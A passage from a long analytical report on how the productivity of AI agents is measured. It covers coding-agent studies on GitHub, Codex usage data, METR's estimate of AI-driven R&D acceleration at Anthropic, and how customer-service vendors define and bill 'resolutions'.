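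The tests also leave out most work that involves other people. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, and GDPval excludes tasks that require communication between people or the use of a company's own software. Brand and Burnham expect that when agents score highly, people will spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking, much as programmers now do, rather than hand whole jobs over to agents.

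Clients also pay for someone to take responsibility for the work. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes work that ends on delivery from work for which someone remains responsible afterwards. An architect may have to correct a floor plan when the builder finds a pipe in the wrong place, and an accountant may have to defend a tax return two years later. The tests end on delivery, but a freelancer's $200 may also have paid for revisions and for someone to complain to, so an agent that produces the same file for $50 has not necessarily saved the client $150.

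Finally, the prices come from past sales. A client who has bought an advertisement has no use for another copy, so the "dollars earned" in these tests are not income an agent could collect today. If agents can make such advertisements cheaply, the price will fall, and clients may order more of them or want something else. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was already shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. The Remote Labor Index keeps the same 240 projects, which lets researchers compare agents over time but makes the projects less representative of what clients now buy.

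## Activity records from software development

A whole-task test ends when the agent hands over its work, but a company gains only if that work leads to something useful. Researchers can follow the work further in software than in most trades, because programmers' tools record each stage from the first line of code to the version that users download. These records are also available when developers refuse to work without AI. Such refusals made METR's second trial unreliable, as Becker, Rush and colleagues explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026).

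### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete, which GitHub launched in 2022, suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents, such as Claude Code running on the developer's computer, edit files and run tests while the developer watches. Autonomous agents, such as OpenAI's Codex running remotely, work on a whole task alone and return the result for review.

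The table shows how much developers produced at each stage after adopting all three.

| Stage | What counts as one | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | A line added or changed | 17.3 times |
| Files | A file with changes in it | 3.9 times |
| Commits | A batch of related changes, saved together | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | A proposal to add changes to a project, which others can review | 2.5 times |
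| Projects | A project the developer worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | A packaged version for users | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 per cent, projects by 50 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. Autocomplete alone raised commits by about 40 per cent, and autocomplete with interactive agents raised them by 140 per cent. A company that judged these tools by commits would report six times the gain of one that counted releases.

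The developers decided for themselves when to start using AI, so Demirer and colleagues had to estimate what those developers would have done without it. They first identified when each developer started. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, supplied confidential records for its Copilot tools. For Claude Code, the researchers used the date a developer first saved a CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions for the agent. They then matched each developer with another who had been about as active over the previous 12 weeks and had also submitted code on the corresponding date one year earlier.

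The one-year gap avoids two problems with comparing developers in the same week. Some who seemed not to use AI might have been using it privately, which would hide part of the effect. Those who really were still avoiding AI in late 2025 might have been less active for other reasons, which would exaggerate the effect.

Another problem is that developers may install an agent because they are about to start a large project, and would have written more code that month anyway. Demirer and colleagues tested for this by applying the same method to two tools that contain no AI, GitHub's paid subscription and the Dockerfile (a set of instructions for packaging a program so that it runs on other machines). If people adopted tools at the start of busy periods, output should have jumped after these too, but the effects were very small. The result is reassuring but not conclusive, because developers often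 add a Dockerfile when much of the code already exists, whereas they would install a coding agent at the beginning.

The estimated 40 per cent rise in commits from autocomplete is larger than the 26 per cent rise in completed tasks in randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company. The method may therefore overstate the effect somewhat, although the developers and the unit of output were different.

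The percentages are averages of each developer's own change, so they can differ from a company's total gain. If one developer goes from 2 commits a week to 4 and another goes from 50 to 55, the average gain is 55 per cent, but their combined commits rise from 52 to 59, a gain of 13 per cent. The least active developers did gain the most, so total commits probably rose by much less than 180 per cent.

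Demirer and colleagues could calculate a percentage change in releases only for developers who had released something in the 11 weeks before adoption. Among Claude Code users, 2,800 of about 17,300 had done so. The 30 per cent figure therefore excludes people who used an agent to release their first product. Because the figures for commits and releases describe partly different people, the loss between the two stages could be larger or smaller for any one group.

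The study estimated no separate effect of autonomous agents on releases because these agents can't release software themselves, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article from the MIT Sloan business school. The 30 per cent combines gains of 10 per cent from autocomplete and 20 per cent among people who adopted agents. Many of these adopters used both autonomous and interactive agents, so the 20 per cent includes their extra releases.

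A count of releases also leaves out their size. A version with ten new features counts the same as one with a single bug fix, and many projects publish on a fixed schedule regardless of how much code is ready. The study's length may also matter, because it followed developers for at most 30 weeks and stopped at the end of 2025, and some products take longer than that to finish.

The largest gap in the evidence is companies' internal software, such as a bank's payment system or a retailer's stock program, because the main results come from public projects. More of the coding gain could be lost before internal software comes into use, because security staff and managers have to approve changes, or less could be lost, because the software doesn't have to attract users. Demirer and colleagues could infer quality only from ratings and downloads. This is a serious limit because project maintainers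 would reject about half of the AI-written code that passes automated tests.

### New apps and their users

Releasing a program doesn't guarantee that people will use it. Demirer and colleagues collected monthly figures on new programs on the App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. From mid-2025, the number of new apps rose sharply on the App Store and the Chrome Web Store, rose slightly on Google Play, and hardly changed on SourceForge.

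Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The pattern resembles one in publishing. Reimers and Waldfogel, cited by Demirer and colleagues, report that AI tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell.

People have limited time to spend on their phones, so total use could stay flat even if the new apps were better than those they replaced. Demirer and colleagues considered one version of this explanation, that people are moving to niche apps that suit them better, and found little support for it. If that were happening, more of the new apps should have gained at least a small following. The researchers can't tell whether most of the additional apps are poor or whether good ones are taking a long time to be noticed.

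Ratings and downloads also miss some value. A physiotherapist who builds an app for 30 patients may save hours every week, but the app would count as a failure. Such cases would have to be very common to change the overall result, and nobody has measured how common they are.

### How human work limits the gain

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model of bottlenecks. Each stage combines the previous stage's output with more work. Someone has to check that a batch of code does what it should, decide whether it belongs in the project, and judge when the product is ready. If AI multiplies the code while people do the same amount of checking and deciding, unchecked code piles up.

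How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a producer can replace one input with another. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. At that value, if human effort becomes 10 per cent more expensive relative to AI-written code, a producer who wants to keep costs down will use only about 2.5 per cent more code for each hour of human effort. An elasticity of zero would mean that the inputs must be used in fixed proportions, just as a second taxi is useless without a second driver.

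**Illustration, with equal weights chosen for simplicity: Y = (0.5 X⁻³ + 0.5 H⁻³)^(−1/3)**

Y is finished output, X is the input that AI produces, and H is human effort, which stays at 1. The power of −3 follows from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. When X doubles, the sum in brackets is 0.0625 + 0.5 = 0.5625, and output is 1.21. The last column shows the result if the elasticity were 1, which makes output √(X × H).

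| AI-produced input (X) | Output, elasticity 0.25 | Output, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 3.16 |
| Unlimited | 1.26 | Unlimited |

Doubling the AI's contribution raises output by 21 per cent, and an unlimited contribution raises it by only 26 per cent. As X grows, its term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, leaving only the 0.5 for human effort. A company that has already doubled the AI's contribution would therefore gain little more output from a faster coding agent.

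The gain shrinks again at every human stage. The 21 per cent gain falls to 9 per cent after a second stage of the same kind and to 4 per cent after a third. A tool's benefit therefore depends heavily on the stage at which it enters. Autocomplete helps only with writing lines of code, which five more stages follow, while an agent that prepares a complete pull request leaves only two.

The illustration keeps human effort fixed. Demirer and colleagues do the same when they trace a gain through their model, but they call this a significant simplification. Developers can use time saved on writing code to review more of it. If human effort on the later stage rises by 20 per cent while X doubles, output rises by 42 per cent instead of 21 per cent. Mert Demirer therefore suggested to Eastwood that companies move people towards merging, releasing and maintaining software. The 26 per cent limit also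 disappears if AI takes over the human stage completely.

The elasticity of 0.25 is less firmly established than the figures for commits and releases, because Demirer and colleagues inferred it from how the gains shrink from one measure to the next, which could have other causes. The gain in files is less than a quarter of the gain in lines of code. If AI uses more lines than a person would to do the same job, much of that drop doesn't come from a human bottleneck. Developers may also release little more because their users don't want more.

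### Tokens, running time and task length

Companies that sell coding agents have much fuller records of how people use them than GitHub does, but those records mostly stop before the stages where the gains shrink. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed the use of Codex in the first half of 2026, when people were also using it for documents, data and other office work. The number of weekly users grew more than fivefold in five months, and each week over a tenth of users had at least three agents working at once at some point.

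All six people who wrote the study were working for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors from universities, and OpenAI supplied the data. Nothing suggests that they counted wrongly, but OpenAI earns more when people use Codex more, and it decides which of its records researchers may see.

Johnston and colleagues report that in June 2026 the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens as in November 2025, and the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many. They are fairly careful to describe these figures as usage, and they cite Demirer and colleagues for the point that large gains on tasks may produce little finished output. A reader could still easily mistake the figures for measures of productivity.

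A token count is closer to a measure of cost than of benefit. A newer model may reason at length before answering a question that an older model answered in a paragraph, and an agent that keeps repeating a failed repair keeps generating tokens. A company that pays for its tokens has at least judged them worth buying, but OpenAI's staff can use unlimited tokens, so their totals aren't evidence of even that judgment.

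Running time, the hours that agents spend working for a user, has the same fault. If one agent repairs a program in ten minutes and another takes three hours to make the same repair, the slower one is credited with 18 times as much work. Running time does show that people are willing to leave agents alone for longer, which may reflect trust or may only mean that nobody is waiting for the result.

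The third measure looks most like value. An AI classifier estimates how long an experienced person would need to do each requested task. The share of individual Codex users who had made at least one request estimated to need more than eight hours of human work grew nearly tenfold after the start of 2026.

That share can grow just because people make more requests, even if the requests get no harder. Suppose one request in a hundred is for a task of more than eight hours. Someone who makes 10 requests has about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one, and someone who makes 100 has a 63 per cent chance, so heavier use alone would raise the share more than sixfold. It is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because Johnston and colleagues present plenty of other evidence that people are delegating larger tasks, but the tenfold figure exaggerates the change in the typical request.

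The classifier's estimate is also based on the request, so it is the same whether Codex delivers a working program or fails. Even when the program works, the eight hours are a saving only if somebody would otherwise have spent them. To protect users' privacy, the researchers relied on automated labels and did not read the messages. They checked another classifier's labels against the job titles of some OpenAI staff, and it put over 90 per cent of engineers in the right group. But recognising an engineer from a month of requests is much easier than estimating the hours in a single task.

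Usage data are better evidence of how far agents have spread. Codex produced 99.8 per cent of the tokens that OpenAI's workers generated across Codex and ChatGPT, 63.3 per cent of those generated by organisations' accounts, and 16.5 per cent of those generated by individuals. Fewer than 1 per cent of active individual users had tried Codex in the previous four weeks, so a small number of people generated the individuals' Codex tokens. To learn what the tokens are worth, a company would have to track what they produced, for example by checking which of an agent's changes were still in the product three months later.

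### Productivity inside AI companies

AI companies are among the heaviest users of agents, and the output they care most about is a better model, but some estimates of their productivity start from code. Kwa applied the bottleneck argument in reverse to Anthropic's researchers, though other METR staff dispute the resulting estimate. If researchers spent half their time on non-coding work that AI could not speed up, and wrote only the code they needed, they could at most double the amount of code they wrote. Anthropic's code output had more than doubled, so Kwa inferred that AI must have sped up the rest of the research too. The inference fails if AI writes longer code than people do, or if people now write programs that the research doesn't need.

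METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving. A small team worked inside the company for 11 weeks between August and October, interviewing around 15 employees and studying internal data on computing power, staffing and unreleased models. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8.

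Access to unreleased models made a difference to this estimate. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an outsider who saw only public models could have concluded that Anthropic had made one large jump and otherwise kept to its old pace.

The result depends on how METR did the calculation. Other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR explained that lower figure by suggesting that Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The tests also cover well-specified tasks, so a doubling on the index does not necessarily mean that the models became useful twice as fast.

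METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI had caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic's progress, estimated at 1.9 times the old rate, would have been about 1.2 times that rate without AI's extra help. METR could not measure AI's share because Anthropic has no second laboratory working without AI for comparison.

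Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind that judgement. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks. METR was able to disclose the removal. It says much of the removed evidence was open to several interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. METR took no payment apart from free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague reviewed that person's work.

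Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much more work researchers would have to do to achieve a doubling. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the removed evidence. Models improve through better methods and more training compute, so if only the methods speed up, they have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumed that labour and experiments matter about equally and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 1. Output then grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to do four to nine times as much work. Cotra raised this to about ten times because new ideas get harder to find. That is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report.

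This calculation is very sensitive to the elasticity. At 0.25, with equal weights and no additional computing power for experiments, even unlimited labour would speed up the discovery of better methods by only 26 per cent. In that case, AI could not have doubled Anthropic's progress just by doing more of the researchers' work. Either bottlenecks limit AI research less than they limit open-source software development, perhaps because AI also helps researchers get more from each experiment, or METR's estimate is too high. The agreement with the staff's own figure is weak support, because developers in METR's first trial greatly misjudged their speed.

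By contrast, Google DeepMind's October 2026 *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the laboratory, although AI wrote most of its production code. Some parts of the research were becoming automated, but people were still involved.

DeepMind found much more AI-written code but little change in the final product, as the bottleneck model would predict. This result doesn't contradict METR's finding, because the two companies may use AI differently and may have measured their progress differently. DeepMind also assessed itself, whereas METR is an outside body that could publish its conclusion but not most of its evidence.

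Both companies have reasons to care about the answer. Investors may welcome faster progress, but Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is reached if AI doubles the pace of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

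A month after DeepMind's report, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He may have been describing newer work or presenting the company in a better light. His claim could also be consistent with the report. If better methods are getting harder to find, AI could have contributed a great deal by keeping DeepMind's progress from slowing, without visibly speeding it up.

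## Contracts that charge for completed outcomes

Under outcome-based pricing, the vendor charges for each agreed result, so the invoice also shows how many tasks an agent has completed. A company can ignore a misleading count of tokens or commits, but it has to pay an invoice. Taylor's claim that agents make productivity measurable relies heavily on contracts like these. How much a buyer can learn from the count depends on how the contract defines a result, which varies considerably between vendors.

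### What five vendors charge for

Fin, a customer service agent made by the company formerly called Intercom, costs $0.99 per resolution. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* describes two kinds of resolution, which cost the same. A resolution is confirmed when the customer replies with something like "That helped", and assumed when the customer gets an answer and leaves without asking for more help. When Fin runs inside another company's help desk software, it treats 24 hours of silence as an assumed resolution.

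Salesforce, which completed its purchase of Fin in September (Salesforce, 2026), also sells its own service agent at $2 a resolution. Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* gives the formal definition of a resolution, as provided by Prasad Raje, a senior vice-president at Salesforce. The customer and the agent must exchange at least two turns, and the customer's last feedback must not be explicitly negative. The customer must also either finish without going to a human or give explicitly positive feedback. If the customer stops replying, Salesforce counts the case as resolved after two hours, or after ten minutes on the phone.

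HubSpot has charged 50 cents per resolved conversation since April 2026. According to HubSpot's *Understand the customer agent*, a conversation counts as resolved only if the agent shared a source, such as a help article, or performed an action, such as a password reset. The customer must also not ask for a person within 72 hours of their last message.

Zendesk also waits 72 hours, but then has a language model read the conversation and judge whether the agent solved the problem. If the conversation passes, it counts against the buyer's resolution allowance. If it fails, Zendesk labels it "contained" and doesn't charge for it.

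Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* says the company will agree on clear criteria with each customer in advance. These can cover prevented cancellations and extra sales as well as solved problems.

| Vendor | Customer goes silent after an answer | Customer comes back | Case goes to a person | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | Charge | Refund, if in the same conversation | Free if the customer asks; charge if the buyer designed the handover into a procedure | Fixed rules |
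| Zendesk | Charge after 72 hours, if the model approves | Follow-up within 72 hours holds off the charge | Free | Zendesk's language model |
| Salesforce | Charge after 2 hours (10 minutes by phone) | Only the original session counts | Free, unless the last feedback is positive | Fixed rules |
| HubSpot | Charge after 72 hours | No refund after 72 hours; a later email can bring a second charge | Free only if the customer prompts it | Fixed rules |
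| Sierra | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Free "in most cases" | Criteria agreed in advance |

### Silence, returns and handovers

Fin, Zendesk, Salesforce and HubSpot all charge for some cases in which the customer never said that the agent had helped. Most people don't write back to say thank you, just as most of Taobao's customers left no rating, so a vendor that could charge only for confirmed successes would go unpaid for much of its good work.

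But a silent customer may also have given up. Martin asked Raje whether someone who closes the tab and goes to a competitor counts as a successful resolution. Raje replied that Salesforce has "no visibility into why or what they do next". Salesforce had promised when it announced the pricing that it wouldn't charge if a customer "walks away unhappy", but under the formal definition that holds only if the customer complains first. Sher says Fin charges the buyer $0.99 when a frustrated customer leaves without asking for help, but not if it detects the frustration and hands the case to a person.

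Buyers can easily misread these rules. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* describes a charge "only when a customer confirms", which leaves out assumed resolutions. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a thread on Intercom's forum, a buyer objected to paying for conversations that an employee had stepped into, arguing that an employee would only do so to solve the problem. Intercom admitted that it had wrongly told customers at an event that an employee's reply would cancel the charge, when only a request from the customer does.

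Under an earlier version of its terms, HubSpot did not count a conversation as resolved if it was handed over to a person within 72 hours. Since August 2026 at the latest, the terms have excluded a conversation only if the customer prompted the handover, so the buyer still pays when an employee spots a wrong answer and takes over the case. If HubSpot changed its counting along with its wording, a buyer's resolution rate could have risen over the summer without any improvement in the agent.

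The rules differ most for problems that come back. Suppose the agent emails a customer instructions for fixing a fault, and the fault returns four days later. If the customer replies in the same conversation, Fin cancels the original charge, even one from an earlier billing period. HubSpot keeps the original charge and can add another if its agent answers again. If the customer phones instead, the buyer still pays the original fee under either contract, plus the employee's time on the call.

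### Fin's change from resolutions to outcomes

On 12 March 2026 Fin began charging for some conversations that it hands to an employee. A buyer can write a procedure, a set of steps for a certain kind of case, that ends with this handoff. For a disputed payment, Fin might collect the details, look up the transaction and pass everything to the billing team. Each such handoff costs $0.99, the same as a resolution. Fin also charges $0.99 for establishing that a sales prospect is unsuitable and $9.99 for finding a suitable one.

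Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) reasonably argues that the old measure gave no credit for useful work when company policy required a person to approve the result. A vendor that earns nothing for handing a case to a person also has a motive to keep cases away from people who ought to see them.

The drawback is that the invoice no longer shows how many cases were solved without staff. Intercom put Fin's average resolution rate at 67 per cent in March. Suppose that Fin resolves 6,700 of 10,000 conversations, and that 500 of the remaining 3,300 end in a planned handover. The buyer pays for 7,200 outcomes, but employees still work on 3,300 cases. Buyers can still find the resolution rate, which Intercom reports separately.

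The charge can also depend on where the buyer writes an instruction. Intercom says it charges for a handover if the instruction to make it is part of a procedure, but not if it is a general rule for the whole account. Two companies that send every payment dispute to the same kind of employee could therefore pay different amounts. For phone calls, Intercom counts an outcome when the call ends after the caller has asked a question and received at least one answer, so the count is closer to the number of calls answered than the number of problems solved.

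### From the invoice to the saving

The fee and the 67 per cent resolution rate in this example are Fin's, and the other figures are invented. A company receives 10,000 conversations in a month and pays for 6,700 resolutions at $0.99 each, or $6,633. An employee's answer costs $6, so the company appears to have avoided $40,200 of work.

The agent didn't save the company anything on some of those 6,700 customers. Suppose 1,005 of them (15 per cent) later phone an employee about the same problem, and another 1,340 (20 per cent) would have found the answer on their own without the agent. The agent then replaced an employee's answer in the remaining 4,355 cases.

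| Assumption | Staff cost avoided | Net saving after fees |
|---|---|---|
| Every billed case replaces an employee's answer | $40,200 | $33,567 |
| 1,005 customers go to an employee anyway | $34,170 | $27,537 |
| 1,340 others would have helped themselves | $26,130 | $19,497 |

The invoice is $6,633 in all three rows. If the 1,005 customers had returned to the same conversation instead of phoning, Fin would have refunded $995, so the invoice would have reflected part of the problem.

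The $19,497 is only the value of employees' time, and it becomes cash only if staffing or some other spending falls. At $30 an hour, an answer that costs $6 takes an employee 12 minutes, so 4,355 answers take 871 hours, a month's work for five or six people. If the company leaves three vacancies unfilled as a result, it saves $14,400 in wages and is $7,767 better off after paying Fin $6,633. If it keeps the same staff and finds nothing else useful for them to do, it is $6,633 worse off.

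Using the average cost of an answer can also overstate net value, because agents tend to finish the easier cases. If the 6,700 billed cases would have cost $4 each and the other 3,300 cost about $10 each, the average is still $6, but the net value of the 4,355 replaced answers falls from $19,497 to $10,787.

Cases the agent fails to resolve can also cost more to handle than before. Matt Price, chief executive of the rival vendor Crescendo, says in *HubSpot Joins the Outcome-Based Pricing Revolution* (Fisher, 2026) that a 60 per cent success rate leaves 40 per cent of customers who "have to do something else" after dealing with the AI. If each of the 3,300 unresolved cases takes an employee one extra minute because the customer is annoyed or has to repeat the story, that adds $1,650 a month, which doesn't appear on any vendor's invoice. Price has an interest in criticising resolution rates,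 since Crescendo charges only if the customer is happy at the end, but the extra work is plausible.

### What the vendor has reason to improve

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed the general problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), which studies workers who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores and who neglects whatever the tests leave out. Effort is limited, so a stronger reward for the measured task draws effort away from the others. In the extreme case, where the worker cares only about total effort and not about how it is divided between tasks, even a small bonus for the measured task makes the worker abandon the unmeasured one. If the employer badly needs both, a fixed wage works better than the bonus.

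George Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, asked how strongly to reward a measure that only partly follows what the employer values. The answer depends on whether the actions that raise the measure also create value. In a simple version of the model, the worker doesn't mind risk and the cost of effort rises with its square. The best payment per unit is then:

**b = average of (V × P) ÷ average of P²**

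P is the amount by which one more unit of effort raises the measure, and V is the amount by which it raises true value. Suppose each unit of a vendor's effort adds one billed case, so P is 1. If every case is worth $6 to the buyer, V is $6 and the best fee is $6. If only half the cases are worth $6, the rest are worth nothing, and the vendor can't tell which are which, the best fee is $3. A high fee would pay for a lot of useless effort.

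A vendor that can tell them apart creates a more serious problem. The table shows three changes Fin's developers could make, each affecting 100 of the example company's customers.

| Change to the agent | Extra fees for the vendor | Staff cost the buyer avoids |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 100 questions that used to go to employees | $99 | $600 |
| Correct a wrong answer that 100 customers accept in silence before phoning | $0 | $600 |
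| Make it harder to ask for a person, so that 100 customers give up and phone | $99 | $0 |

Correcting the wrong answer earns the vendor nothing because it has already charged for those conversations. Hiding the route to a person earns the vendor as much as answering 100 new questions. Nothing suggests that Fin's developers make such choices deliberately, and a buyer who noticed would probably leave. But a company that tests hundreds of small changes and keeps those that raise the resolution rate could drift this way unintentionally. Aisling O'Reilly, Intercom's head of pricing, told Stripe that "the entire company is now focused on driving resolution rates". O'Reilly meant this as an advantage for customers, which it is for the first change in the table.

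Holmström and Milgrom's result suggests paying less for each resolution when a company cares a lot about things it can't measure, such as whether customers feel well treated. The company could pay the rest of the price as a fixed fee. Sierra already offers mixed pricing, though for a different reason. It suggests charging per conversation for agents that only greet and route customers, since that work has no obvious outcome.

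### Evidence from older performance contracts

Makers of aircraft engines have sold maintenance in a similar way for much longer. If an airline pays for the labour and parts in each repair, the maker earns more when engines break down. Under a performance-based contract, the airline instead pays for how much the engines fly, so a breakdown costs the maker money.

José Guajardo, Morris Cohen and colleagues (2012) used a large manufacturer's records in *Impact of Performance-Based Contracting on Product Reliability* to compare aircraft engines under performance-based contracts with engines under other contracts. Engines were 25 to 40 per cent more reliable under performance-based contracts. The data are consistent with two explanations, more frequent scheduled maintenance and better work at each visit. Airlines choose their contracts, and those with the most to gain from reliable engines may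 choose differently from others. Guajardo and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, which is less convincing than random assignment but much better than a simple comparison.

The result supports the main claim for outcome-based pricing, that a vendor does better work when failure costs it money. It applies only partly to customer service. An airline knows when an engine has stopped working, and the engine's maker can't record that failure as a success. When a customer stops replying, a company can't be sure whether the problem was solved.

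Results are less encouraging where the contractor has some control over the measure. Yujing Shen (2003), in *Selection Incentives in a Performance-Based Contracting System*, found that after Maine linked addiction treatment providers' funding to their results, the share of state-funded clients with the most severe problems fell. It did not fall among patients whose treatment the contracts didn't cover. Providers seem to have improved their results partly by treating people who were easier to help.

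Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke (2004) found in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* that American job-training agencies, which had some freedom over when to record whether a trainee had found work, chose dates that improved their scores. This appears to have made the training less effective. Vendors of AI agents set a waiting period in their standard terms instead of choosing a date for each customer. With a two-hour period, Salesforce will count more unsolved problems as solved than HubSpot will with 72 hours. Even 72 hours may be too short, since many of Taobao's customers came back within a week.

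### How much risk moves to the vendor

When Intercom launched Fin in 2023, O'Reilly told Stripe, customers hesitated to pay "for something that might not work". Charging only for resolutions shifted that risk to Intercom, which lost money at first. Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* that Intercom expected each resolution to cost $1.21 to deliver, 22 cents more than the price.

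Charging for completed outcomes gives a vendor a strong motive to improve its agent. Suppose each attempt costs 40 cents in computing. If the agent resolves 30 per cent of conversations, each resolution costs $1.33 and the vendor loses money at a price of $0.99. At 67 per cent, each resolution costs 60 cents. A vendor that sells a licence for each employee would instead lose revenue as its agent improved. Stripe describes a company with 1,000 service employees that might need only 200 once Fin works well.

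Some vendors have gone further and offered money back. The GTMnow Podcast mentions a guarantee of up to $1 million if Fin misses its resolution targets. 董 reports in *Salesforce为例，AI改变软件“定价模式”* that Cognition, which makes a coding agent, promises business customers up to $10 million in credit if it doesn't deliver engineering work worth at least what they paid. A credit is worth less than a cash refund to a customer who wants to leave, and someone still has to decide what the engineering work was worth.

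Changing the unit can also change the price substantially. HubSpot's agent used to cost $1 per conversation, according to MarTech's *HubSpot moves to outcome-based pricing for some Breeze AI agents*. It now costs 50 cents per resolution, and HubSpot says it resolves 65 per cent of conversations, so the average conversation costs 32.5 cents, about two-thirds less than before. Salesforce kept its $2 price but now charges it per resolution instead of per conversation. At the 70 per cent resolution rate that Salesforce reports for its own help site, the average conversation would cost $1.40.

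The vendor usually risks no more than its fee. If an agent wrongly tells 100 customers that they can return an $80 product, and the company honours the promise, the mistake costs the company $8,000, while a refund of every fee would return $99. The buyer also pays to connect the agent to its systems and write the procedures, whether or not the agent resolves anything.

Buyers who pay in advance also take back some of the risk. Mansfield, whose consultancy advises companies on negotiating with vendors, writes that Salesforce sells its resolutions in packs of at least 1,000. Fin's plan for other companies' help desks costs $49 a month and includes 50 resolutions, which expire if unused. A company that uses only five in a month pays $9.80 for each, more than an employee's answer costs in the example.

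### Where the outcome is easy to define

An outcome-based contract also requires the buyer and vendor to define success in writing. A company that buys 200 licences doesn't have to agree with the vendor on what counts as a solved problem, and may never have decided this internally. Even a poor definition gives employees something specific to test and dispute.

The consulting firm Bain thinks outcome-based pricing has become established in customer support because a resolved conversation is "observable, attributable, and contractible". Both sides can see whether it happened, agree that the agent caused it and write it into a contract. Bain says most other work doesn't meet these conditions. Companies argue about which advertisement produced a sale, hiring decisions pass through many people and systems, and nobody has a consistent measure of a programmer's productivity.

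The vendors' terms suggest that Bain is too generous about customer support. Anyone can observe that a conversation ended, but not whether the customer's problem was solved. Attribution is also only partly settled, because the log can't show which customers would otherwise have needed an employee.

A useful test from Bain is to ask who bears the risk of poor quality. A contract pays for an output if the vendor gets paid whether or not the work creates value, and for an outcome if payment depends on business results. By that test, an assumed resolution falls in between, because the buyer bears the risk that a silent customer is unhappy and the vendor bears the risk that the customer speaks up.

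Vendors could avoid the problem of silence by charging for revenue or savings, and some have begun to. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, told investors in August 2026 that customers could sign contracts based on the extra sales its agents bring in or the service costs they save. According to 董, Benioff wants to be able to charge $2 because Salesforce has earned the customer $20 or $40. Revenue and savings are much closer to what the buyer values, but they are harder to attribute to the agents. The same article cites Stripe's warning that a rise in sales may come from a new product, a marketing campaign or the time of year, and that customers may dispute the bill unless the contract has clear attribution rules. Charging for resolutions avoids most of these disputes, but resolutions are less valuable to the buyer.

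Outcome-based pricing is spreading, but only a minority of companies use it. Bain found that about 10 per cent of the AI companies and software vendors it examined based their AI pricing on outcomes, while around 55 per cent charged for outputs and 35 per cent for effort, such as tokens or credits. A 2026 survey by the investment firm ICONIQ, cited by Rike and Buchanan, found that 23 per cent of companies building AI products used outcome-based pricing, up from 18 per cent six months earlier. The 10 and 23 per cent figures can both be right, because a company can use outcome-based pricing for one product while relying mainly on another method.

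Large vendors have continued to move toward charging for outcomes. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reported in August that some major customers could pay OpenAI only for completed tasks, such as customer support enquiries. In November Zendesk introduced plans with unlimited user accounts. Customers on these plans set an "Outcome Budget", and Zendesk evaluates each outcome. But Bain expects such pricing to stay fairly limited for several years, because vendors find the contracts slow to negotiate and hard to bill at scale.

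### Checking the bill

A buyer can get a better measurement than the invoice alone provides. The most informative method is a holdout group, a random set of customers who don't get the agent. The company in the example could withhold the agent from 1,000 of its 10,000 customers for a month, then count how many in each group reach an employee by any route over the next 30 days.

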